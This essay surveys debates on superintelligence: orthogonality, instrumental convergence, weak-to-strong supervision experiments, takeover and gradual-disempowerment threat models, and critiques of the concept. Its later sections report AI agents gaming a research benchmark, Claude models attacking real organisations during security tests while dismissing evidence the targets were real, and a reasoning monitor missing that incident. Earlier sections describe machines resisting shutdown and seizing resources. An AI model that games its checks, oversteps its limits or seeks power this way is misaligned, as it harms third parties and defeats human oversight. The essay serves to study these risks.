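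The argument depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans works the same way whatever counts as good. A route planner can look for the fastest, cheapest or prettiest road, and only the scoring rule changes. Making the planner better at searching does not change the rule. By the same reasoning, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and have no final goal except to calculate the digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible.

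Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

A more serious objection is that an intelligent enough mind might discover moral truths and feel bound to act on them. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, the objection fails, but Bostrom says the thesis does not depend on Hume. Some other desire might be strong enough to override the moral belief, or a mind might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be very good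 at planning.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, which will maximise whatever reward it receives.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it removes one reason for confidence that a superintelligence would be safe, but gives no reason to think that a dangerous one is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, because both served survival and growth. What an organism learns depends on what it needs. This doesn't refute Bostrom, since machines need not develop as animals did, but it does affect how likely dangerous goals are. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, so their goals are unlikely to be a random draw from all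 possible goals. But companies then train the models to earn high scores, and a score captures only part of what people want.

### Predicting the result without the moves

If a machine is much more intelligent than the people watching it, they cannot work out exactly what it will do, but they may still be able to predict the outcome. Suppose a weak chess player watches Garry Kasparov, at his peak, play an ordinary grandmaster. If she can guess one in three of his moves, her chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in 12 billion billion. But she can say before the game starts that Kasparov will probably win.

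She can do this because she knows what he is trying to achieve and how good he is at it. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city cannot foresee each turn a taxi driver will take, but can expect to reach the airport. Such predictions are possible even with a thermostat. Nobody knows when it will switch the heating on next week, but the room will be at about 20 degrees.

The prediction fails if skill does not decide the contest. For example, if Kasparov started without his queen, the grandmaster would almost certainly beat him. It also fails if the onlooker is wrong about the goal; for example, a father playing his young daughter may be trying to lose.

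People might not know a superintelligence's final goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is meant to help them predict some of its behaviour anyway. It holds that some intermediate goals are useful across such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Similarly, someone who has no idea which attack Kasparov is planning in a chess game can still expect him to protect his king, because hardly any plan works otherwise.

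Bostrom discusses five such goals and gives circumstances in which each would lose its appeal.

| Intermediate goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When an agent might not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An agent that is still running can keep working | An exact copy could carry on instead |
| Keeping its final goal | A future self with a different goal would abandon this one | Others will only make a deal with it if it changes |
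| Becoming more intelligent | Better decisions bring better results | It can get expert advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | The same materials and energy achieve more | Developing it would cost more than it gained |
| More resources | Nearly any project can use more energy and computers | Rivals already hold them |

The pi machine shows how the two theses combine. It is indifferent to people, but more computers would let it calculate more digits, and being switched off would stop it from calculating any more. It therefore has a reason to take resources that people need and to prevent them from switching it off. Bostrom warns that such a machine might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits, and turn against them as soon as that changed.

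A modest goal may not prevent this. An agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to count them repeatedly, in case it had made a mistake. Each check would be worth less than the last, but Bostrom points out that the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside for it. If each check had even a small downside, the agent would eventually stop.

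Other conditions weaken the prediction further. Bostrom's clearest case is a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and he admits that the reasoning gets complicated, in ways nobody fully understands, when there are several superintelligences. The omnipotence test and the pi machine both involve far more power than any existing system has. The thesis also predicts only what an agent would seek, not how it would go about getting it.

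### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard case for alarm to two premises and a conclusion:

1. There is a real chance that people will build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

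They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence of the kind people have, but more of it. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument doesn't prove its conclusion.

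Müller and Cannon then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both premises are about general intelligence, the premise about goals looks false. People can think about their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons, so a mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the problem lies in the premise about control. A program that plays superhuman Go has no information about anything outside the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they argue that a program able to realise such things should also be able to realise that promises are worth keeping and that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it can have the first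 kind of thought but not the second, they write, "the line seems to be arbitrary".

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, but argues that it could judge alternatives only by the goal it already has. A paperclip maker considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will judge each option by how many paperclips it leads to, so it will nearly always keep its present goal.

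In an exceptional case, an AI that wants to make paperclips might give up that goal for the sake of paperclips. A stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and all the paperclips it can find unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. In return, the stronger AI offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, and the paperclip maker agrees. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) concludes from cases like this that a strong version of the thesis is false, because some environments push agents away from some goals, though a weak version survives.

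Häggström treats the moral thoughts similarly. The Go program can consider the claim that killing everyone is bad. But if the program takes "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins", it will reject the claim as false, just as an intelligent person rejects the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

Häggström acknowledges that this reply fails if one morality binds every mind. Such a morality would protect people only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. If each independently had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight, which would lower a 16 per cent risk of catastrophe to 14 per cent. Objective morality also might not favour people. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might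 replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

Häggström is right that one meaning of "intelligence" can serve in both premises, so the argument does not fail in the way Müller and Cannon say. But his reply assumes a machine with a single, clear and stable goal, and he admits that this assumption makes part of his defence circular. People have no such goal, and language models probably do not either. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model would revise its aims on reflection, as people do. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. Making such a system safe would require much the same engineering whichever side was right.

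### Supervising work that nobody can check

If intelligence does not guarantee good goals, people have to supply those goals and check the results. A common way to train an AI assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and the company trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The company then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

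Training a model on human ratings works well as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Raters could not tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the assistant was answering questions about it honestly. Training might then reward work that only looked right. Claude's translation of Bun ran to more than half a million lines, but Bun came with thorough tests, which new software usually lacks.

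In 2023 nobody had a superhuman assistant to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, moved the whole problem down a level. A small language model took the place of the human supervisor, and a much larger one took the place of the superintelligence. The experiment had three stages:

1. Train the small model, the teacher, on correct answers. Then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
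2. Train the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best that it can do. This is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, the student gets 70 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, then the PGR is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

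A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy the teacher's mistakes and score 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because the large model had already learned a great deal, and the labels only had to indicate which question to answer. Similarly, if a new postal clerk sorted letters into complaints and other letters and got a fifth of them wrong, an experienced colleague who looked through the piles would soon see what the clerk was trying to do, and could then do it better.

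The students did beat their teachers almost everywhere, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% with some closer pairs | Going up through models of intermediate size |
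| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training without labels, though most of the gap remained |

On the language questions, rewarding confidence raised the typical result for the smallest teacher and the largest student from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers. But in chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap from the same teacher, which is discouraging if the gap between people and machines is expected to grow. The worst results came from predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new methods.

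They also named two ways the real problem might be harder. A future model will be very good at predicting human behaviour, so it may easily learn what a human marker would say, including the marker's errors, instead of what is true. The student models in the experiment had also been trained on text by people who could already do the tasks, and no such text exists for tasks that no person can do.

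### The follow-ups of 2025 and 2026

Later researchers kept the measure, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three stages and formula. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, theorists have mostly tried to work out when a student will outperform its teacher and by how much. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for tasks with numerical answers and under certain assumptions, the student's advantage is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher. It also traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and to what the training rewards, and advises against training the student for too long because it will learn the teacher's errors. Using a stronger student therefore does not solve the problem of a bad teacher, which is discouraging if the teachers are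 people who do not understand the work.

In 2026, AI began to do the programme's research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on a test about chat answers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their 800 hours cost about $18,000.

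The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Anthropic also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. In the technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a gain of half a point, which could be chance. They suspect that they applied the method badly, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

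The agents, which were researching how to supervise AI, also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to pick it and ignore the teacher. Another found that it could run the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. The human researchers had to supervise the work to catch these tricks and disqualify the entries, and they could do so only because they understood the task well enough to see problems that the scores didn't show.

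In August Anthropic described follow-up work in which Claude trained other models to reduce common failures such as deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. This is closer to a practical use, and it is worthwhile even without a superintelligence. Burns and colleagues had said the same of their own work, because a method that needs less human checking would save money on ordinary models.

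In all of these experiments, the researchers already had the correct answers, so they could calculate the PGR. They would not have those answers for a machine that surpassed every expert, and people would have to trust a method because it had worked on weaker systems. The concept of superintelligence led to a question that researchers can now study quantitatively, but their measurements do not cover the superintelligent systems that prompted it.

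### Could something less do as much harm?

A mind that cannot affect anything is harmless, however intelligent it is, so Sotos argues that the danger lies in what a mind is connected to, such as weapons, laboratories or a police force. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but through the Soviet security services he could have a million people killed in two years of peacetime. Sotos says Stalin could not have done this with the same brain in Switzerland.

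Sotos is most worried about people who use software that is superhuman in only one field. To design a deadly microbe, a malicious biologist needs a program that is excellent at biology, but it doesn't have to be good at anything else. A superintelligence would have to excel at biology and other fields as well, so he expects the narrower program to come first.

He also tries to calculate how much a superintelligence would add to the danger. If N people or machines can each end civilisation, and each has the same probability P of doing so in a given year, the time by which there is an even chance of collapse is:

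T = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 such biologists and a P of one in a million, T is 231 years. Adding one more, human or machine, shortens T by only 28 days.

But this result assumes that the machine is about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates to roughly 50,000 extra biologists. His formula then gives about 13 years instead of 231, a large reduction. He answers that the world will have 50,000 such people before it has such a machine. Even then, the machine would halve the time, from about 14 years to 7. The probabilities are also guesses. His advice to secure laboratories, weapons and power grids is sounder than his arithmetic, because these measures would help against malicious people now and against a superintelligence later.

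People are already trying to misuse today's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts that the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm including surveillance, fraud and biology.

Others argue that an AI could take power from people without being a superintelligence. The philosopher Leonard Dung makes four claims in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment through AI* (2024). He argues that it will be possible by 2100 to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and that if it is possible, someone will build it, because companies and states compete. He also argues that some of this AI will have goals its makers did not intend, because getting goals right is hard, and that such AI will try to disempower people, because power is useful for most goals. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of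 being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41 per cent.

Dung's argument requires a machine with enough ability to win, though that machine could be worse than people at many things. Its claim about power still restates instrumental convergence, an idea from the literature on superintelligence. The claim is less secure here, because a pi machine that reasons perfectly will see every advantage in seizing power, but a system with uneven abilities may not.

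In the online argument over "overwhelming superintelligence", one contributor suggested "takeover-capable AI" for the kind of system Dung has in mind, arguing that individual people have taken over large parts of the world while being cleverer than those around them in only a few ways. Some were mainly good at persuading others to follow them. The term focuses on the abilities that matter for seizing power, such as deception, hacking and strategy, rather than on the rest of Bostrom's "virtually all domains". Its drawback is that nobody can test directly whether a system is capable of takeover. Testers can measure how well a model breaks into a simulated network, but not whether it could defeat a country.

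Another contributor distinguished an AI that people could not control from one that could build such an AI if it had the resources. The distinction is useful in practice because people could keep the second kind in check by limiting its access to computers, but that might come too late to control an AI it had already built.

### Losing control slowly

In all of these cases, a person or machine does the damage on purpose, or at least in pursuit of a goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any person or machine trying to take it. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to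 consider what people want.

A government funded by taxes on wages has to worry about strikes. If nearly all its money came from taxes on data centres, a general strike would cost it little. Voters could in principle insist on their share, but the companies that owned the data centres would have more money for lobbying, and AI might write most of what voters read. Each change would make the others harder to reverse.

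The systems involved would have to do most paid work at lower cost than people, which is roughly what AGI means, but they would not have to outperform the best experts. They could also be perfectly obedient, so solving the problem of unwanted goals would not prevent this outcome. The weak point is the claim that the loss of power would be permanent. People have won back power from kings and landowners before, although those kings and landowners needed them.

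Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative disaster, AI worsens many smaller problems, including manipulation, cyber attacks, surveillance and economic instability. None of them would destroy civilisation alone, but together they weaken it until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. This scenario requires the least capable AI of all, and much of what it involves resembles what existing systems can do. It is also the hardest to measure, because almost any bad news about AI could count as a step towards it. Testing the idea would require specifying in advance which signs of resilience should decline, and how far.

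### The models that broke into real systems

The best evidence about harm from systems below the strict threshold comes from accidents in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The company initially thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was part of the simulation.

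In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation after a closer study. It instead identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Researchers later replayed parts of the run, changing the text to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

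An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but it carried on in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but attacked it, wrongly assuming that the exercise covered it.

The incidents bear on Müller and Cannon's dispute with Häggström. Mythos 5 looked well beyond its exercise for useful means. It tried to get money for a phone number so that it could register an email address, and when that failed it found a free service. But it did not go on to question the task. At least in this run, the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary, between searching widely for means and questioning the task, was real. The research model did stop, which is an example in their favour.

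Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the incidents, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The models did seek accounts and money, a mild form of instrumental convergence, but they did not try to preserve themselves. They were also asked to carry out attacks and ran without the usual safeguards, so the tests are a poor guide to everyday use. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. However, Anthropic is judging its own product, though it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

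In a simulated repeat of the exercise, newer models took seriously harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. More worryingly, a monitor designed to read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. This is a small-scale example of the supervision problem, and it occurred with a model that was not a superintelligence.

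### What each threat requires

The concept of superintelligence led to the orthogonality thesis, the list of convergent goals and the research on weak teachers, all of which also apply to lesser systems. The concept is less useful for describing where danger begins. A ban on superintelligence, which some campaigners want, would directly prevent an AI from overpowering a well-defended world, but most of the other threats in the table could arise without anyone violating the ban.

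| Threat | What the AI would have to do | Does it need superintelligence in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI overpowers a well-defended world | Outwit humanity as a whole | Yes, or something close to it |
| An AI overpowers a badly defended world | Beat the existing defences, perhaps with a few superhuman skills | No |
| An AI builds a successor that nobody can control | Do AI research better than people, with enough computers | Not at first, but the successor might be one |
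| People use AI to kill on a large scale | Give expert help in one dangerous field | No |
| An agent does serious damage while carrying out a task | Work alone for hours with access to real systems | No |
| A few companies or governments gain lasting control | Replace most workers and obey its owners | No |
| People gradually lose influence over their institutions | Do most paid work more cheaply than people | No |
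| Many smaller harms add up to a collapse | Do roughly what current systems do, on a larger scale | No |

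## Does the concept mislead, and would another serve better?

Most threats from AI could arise without a superintelligence, so it is fair to ask why anyone should organise the debate around one. Some critics think the concept does harm even if no one ever builds such a machine. They say it lowers people's opinion of themselves, strengthens the companies that make AI and draws attention away from people whom AI already hurts. Others accept the questions the concept raises but would ask them in different terms.

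### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor takes "superhuman" to mean "human, but more so". Superman fits this definition because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. Flying doesn't make him superhuman, since a rocket can fly too, just as outrunning a sprinter doesn't make a cheetah superhuman. Vallor argues that AI systems feel nothing and have no sense of their place in the world. Calling them superhuman because they solve problems faster suggests that solving problems is all there is to being human.

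Vallor put this to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023, and he asked in reply whether she thought her brain wasn't a machine. She accepts that the brain may be some kind of computer. She was disturbed that Bengio would not at first agree that human intelligence includes much more than current AI tools can do, though he later took a more conciliatory tone. Bengio defines superhuman AI as outperforming people on "a vast array of tasks", and she asks whether everything a person does is a task. OpenAI's charter goes further and counts only economically valuable work, which excludes activities such as playing with a child.

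Part of this objection disappears once the speaker names the task and the comparison group, since nobody thinks less of accountants because calculators are better at long division. Bostrom's definition also doesn't require the machine to be conscious. Vallor agrees that governments urgently need to control powerful and unreliable AI systems better, but she thinks they can do so without the word "superintelligence".

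Vallor's point about tasks is harder to answer. Definitions based on performance cover only what someone can do better or worse. A woman who visits her father in hospital may be dull company, but he would not be better off if a wittier machine came instead. The visit matters partly because she is the one making it. Even a machine that fully met Bostrom's definition would not replace people in everything they care about. Anyone who concludes that superintelligence would make human life pointless makes the mistake Vallor describes.

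She also claims that talk of superhuman AI gradually changes how people see themselves. Her evidence is anecdotal. When she tells audiences that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, someone usually answers, "But so are we." Her own example of cooking suggests that the opposite effect is possible. Microwave ovens made cooking unnecessary for many people, and skilled cooking now has more prestige than it did in the late twentieth century. She hopes that AI will similarly raise the prestige of other human activities.

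### Who gains from the warnings?

In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan argues that warnings about superintelligence serve the companies that build AI. A company that says its technology could destroy humanity, and that less careful rivals will build it anyway, can ask for both enormous investment and light regulation. Forecasts that human-level AI is five to 20 years away also help these companies, because the date is close enough to justify spending now but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it.

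Meanwhile, O'Sullivan writes, existing systems direct the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers and automatically fire those who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse for low pay so that AI can learn to filter out such images.

His best evidence that companies put profit first comes from OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit in order to put humanity ahead of investors. This structure failed its first serious test in November 2023, when the non-profit's board tried to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had opposed him left.

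That is a good reason to distrust a company's promises about superintelligence, but it is not evidence about whether the danger is real. Good had no AI company to promote in 1965, and many of those who now take the concept most seriously, such as Aguirre, want to stop companies from building superintelligence at all. O'Sullivan himself grants that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control, which later helped more practical work on safety.

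He suggests two measures that would also please these campaigners: developers should have to show a system is safe before they release it, and international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. He would also give workers a say in the software that manages them, and give citizens' assemblies real authority over uses such as facial recognition. None of these measures depends on whether superintelligence is coming.

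O'Sullivan's objection to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable is stronger, because people who believe that claim stop asking whether anyone should build superintelligence. But the claim is not part of the concept. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence explicitly makes an exception for a decision to stop.

People with a stake in AI can benefit from doubt as easily as from alarm. From the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, which gave governments a reason to delay regulation. Oil companies later did much the same with global warming. An AI company could use this tactic for a long time, because experts do disagree about superintelligence. Academics can also have a motive to play down grand predictions. In 1973 a report on AI researchers' unkept promises led the British government to cut research funding, and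 researchers who remember such cuts have reason to be wary of promising too much again.

By 2018 there were hints of this kind of politics around superintelligence, but nothing like the tobacco campaign, and most of the doubt seemed honest. One prominent doubter was Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company. Asked in 2016 whether AI could cause human extinction, he replied by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that by 2023 he did consider AI an existential risk, mainly because malicious people could use it. Schmidt's job gave him a reason to sound calm in 2016, just as Altman's gives him a reason to sound alarmed, but neither man's motive shows that what he said was false.

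### Does distant danger crowd out present harm?

By September 2023, heads of government had begun to talk about superintelligence. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary published that month by the Carnegie Endowment, Matt O'Shaughnessy (2023) warned that hype about it could lead governments to neglect existing problems, adopt costly measures such as licences for training AI, and move decisions into security meetings that leave out civil rights groups and poorer countries. As an example of neglect, he pointed to voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies. These applied only to future models more powerful than any then available, so they did little about products already on sale.

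Some of the commentary is out of date. O'Shaughnessy credited recent discoveries mainly to the scientists who put old problems into a form that AI could handle, which no longer describes much of AI's work in mathematics. But better AI doesn't address his warnings, which are about how governments use limited time and political capital.

Swoboda and colleagues examine more formally the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. In their version, it does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, allowing companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future AI.

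Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of these steps. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

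O'Sullivan cites the same order as evidence of distraction, because its strictest duties fell on the developers of very large models. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows what the order would have contained if nobody had worried about superintelligence. Uuk also has a stake in the answer, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

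In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction had filled the news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. One foundation's grants prove little, but this increase is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings had quickly drawn money away from such groups.

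The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, or how much it would matter. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings compared with the control group.

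| What people rated | Scale | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12, possibly chance |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, possibly chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36, possibly chance | +0.07, possibly chance |

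The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. It did not appear in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments show that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or misinformation. But a participant can rate both these problems and the danger in the headlines 8 out of 10, whereas a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether institutions shift their funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

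Other evidence also suggests that not everyone is focused on superintelligence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose three of 24 areas of risk. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. However, the question was about harm by 2030, which favours risks that are already visible.

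Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They report that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Concern rises more when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health. This is discouraging for campaigners who rely on superintelligence to win support, but it also makes it less likely that the idea has captivated the public.

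*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of doomsday, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Some measures address both. A law requiring companies to report serious AI failures would cover a biased hiring program as well as a model that broke into a bank. O'Shaughnessy's worry about political capital still applies to measures that address only one kind, such as a limit on the size of future models, and experiments on headlines can't settle it.

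### When the definition defeats every safeguard

Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Other sceptics add that people would have several later chances to prevent a disaster. They argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until someone had automated the whole economy, that people would have to give it access to weapons, and that people could switch it off.

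Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can choose not to build a superintelligence, but they doubt that people could stop one once it was built. Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains, so it includes persuasion, planning and making money. A superintelligence could therefore earn the money it needed on financial markets and talk people out of switching it off.

This reply shows a risk in using the concept. If a machine is by definition better than people at everything, a writer can dismiss any proposed safeguard by saying that the machine would get round it. But being much better than people at persuasion doesn't mean being able to persuade anyone of anything. Even the best salesman can't sell a car to someone who never meets him. The definition therefore can't settle whether a particular safeguard would fail.

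### A poor goal for research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal, and they mention that people disagree about "superintelligence" in much the same way. They argue that a vague goal gives a false impression of agreement and encourages bad science, because researchers can present almost any result as progress towards it. It also hides choices about values. For example, according to press reports, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Someone who cares more about education or public health would choose a different target.

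They also describe a problem they call "generality debt". A company that promises a system for everything can put off deciding what the system is for, and testers then have no normal conditions to test it under. An engineer can check a lift by loading it with the number of people it has to carry, but there is no equivalent test for a machine that is supposed to do anything.

The researchers recommend many specific goals, a variety of methods, and a bigger role for other disciplines and for the people AI affects. They can't rule out that better definitions, such as the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, would solve the problem, but they think the word "AGI" carries too much hype for that to work.

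Events since then have weakened part of their case. The success of general-purpose models in mathematics, physics and programming shows that pursuing generality has served some specific goals very well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if companies had spread it over many smaller projects.

Their criticism applies even more to superintelligence as a target, since nobody could run the test that DeepMind's definition describes. It does not apply when superintelligence is used as a limiting case, in the way that engineers learn from the Carnot engine without making it the goal of their industry.

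### Drexler's AI services

One option is to keep the word but apply it to something else. The economist Glen Weyl, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years and urges people to think of it as a collective system. This is a useful reminder that people think best together, but it leaves out the question that made the word important, which is what to do about a machine whose work people can't check.

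Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, keeps that question but drops the assumption that superhuman ability has to belong to a single agent. He describes AI as a growing collection of services that each do a task. His main example is translation. A superb translation service might need more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, but its task is only to turn one text into another, and the task ends when the translation is finished. Acquiring more computers or preventing anyone from switching it off would not help it do that.

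This objection to the fear of power-seeking is based on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a superintelligence could have a goal that is limited in scope and time.

Drexler's model still allows an intelligence explosion. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate AI research tasks such as designing networks, testing them and fixing faults. Each improvement then speeds up the next, but the improvement happens across a whole industry. No single system has to rewrite itself, and people can inspect the steps in between. Drexler uses the term "comprehensive AI services" for AI that can do everything, including developing new services on request.

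Learning also works differently in this model. Suppose a self-driving car meets a certain hazard once in 1,000 years of driving. A car that learned only from its own experience would probably never meet it. A fleet of 100,000 cars would meet it about 100 times a year. The manufacturer could test a correction and send it to every car, so the cars themselves would not need the ability to learn.

Drexler does not claim that services would be safe. Criminals could buy them, companies could use them to make addictive products, and someone could use them to build the kind of open-ended agent that Bostrom fears. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

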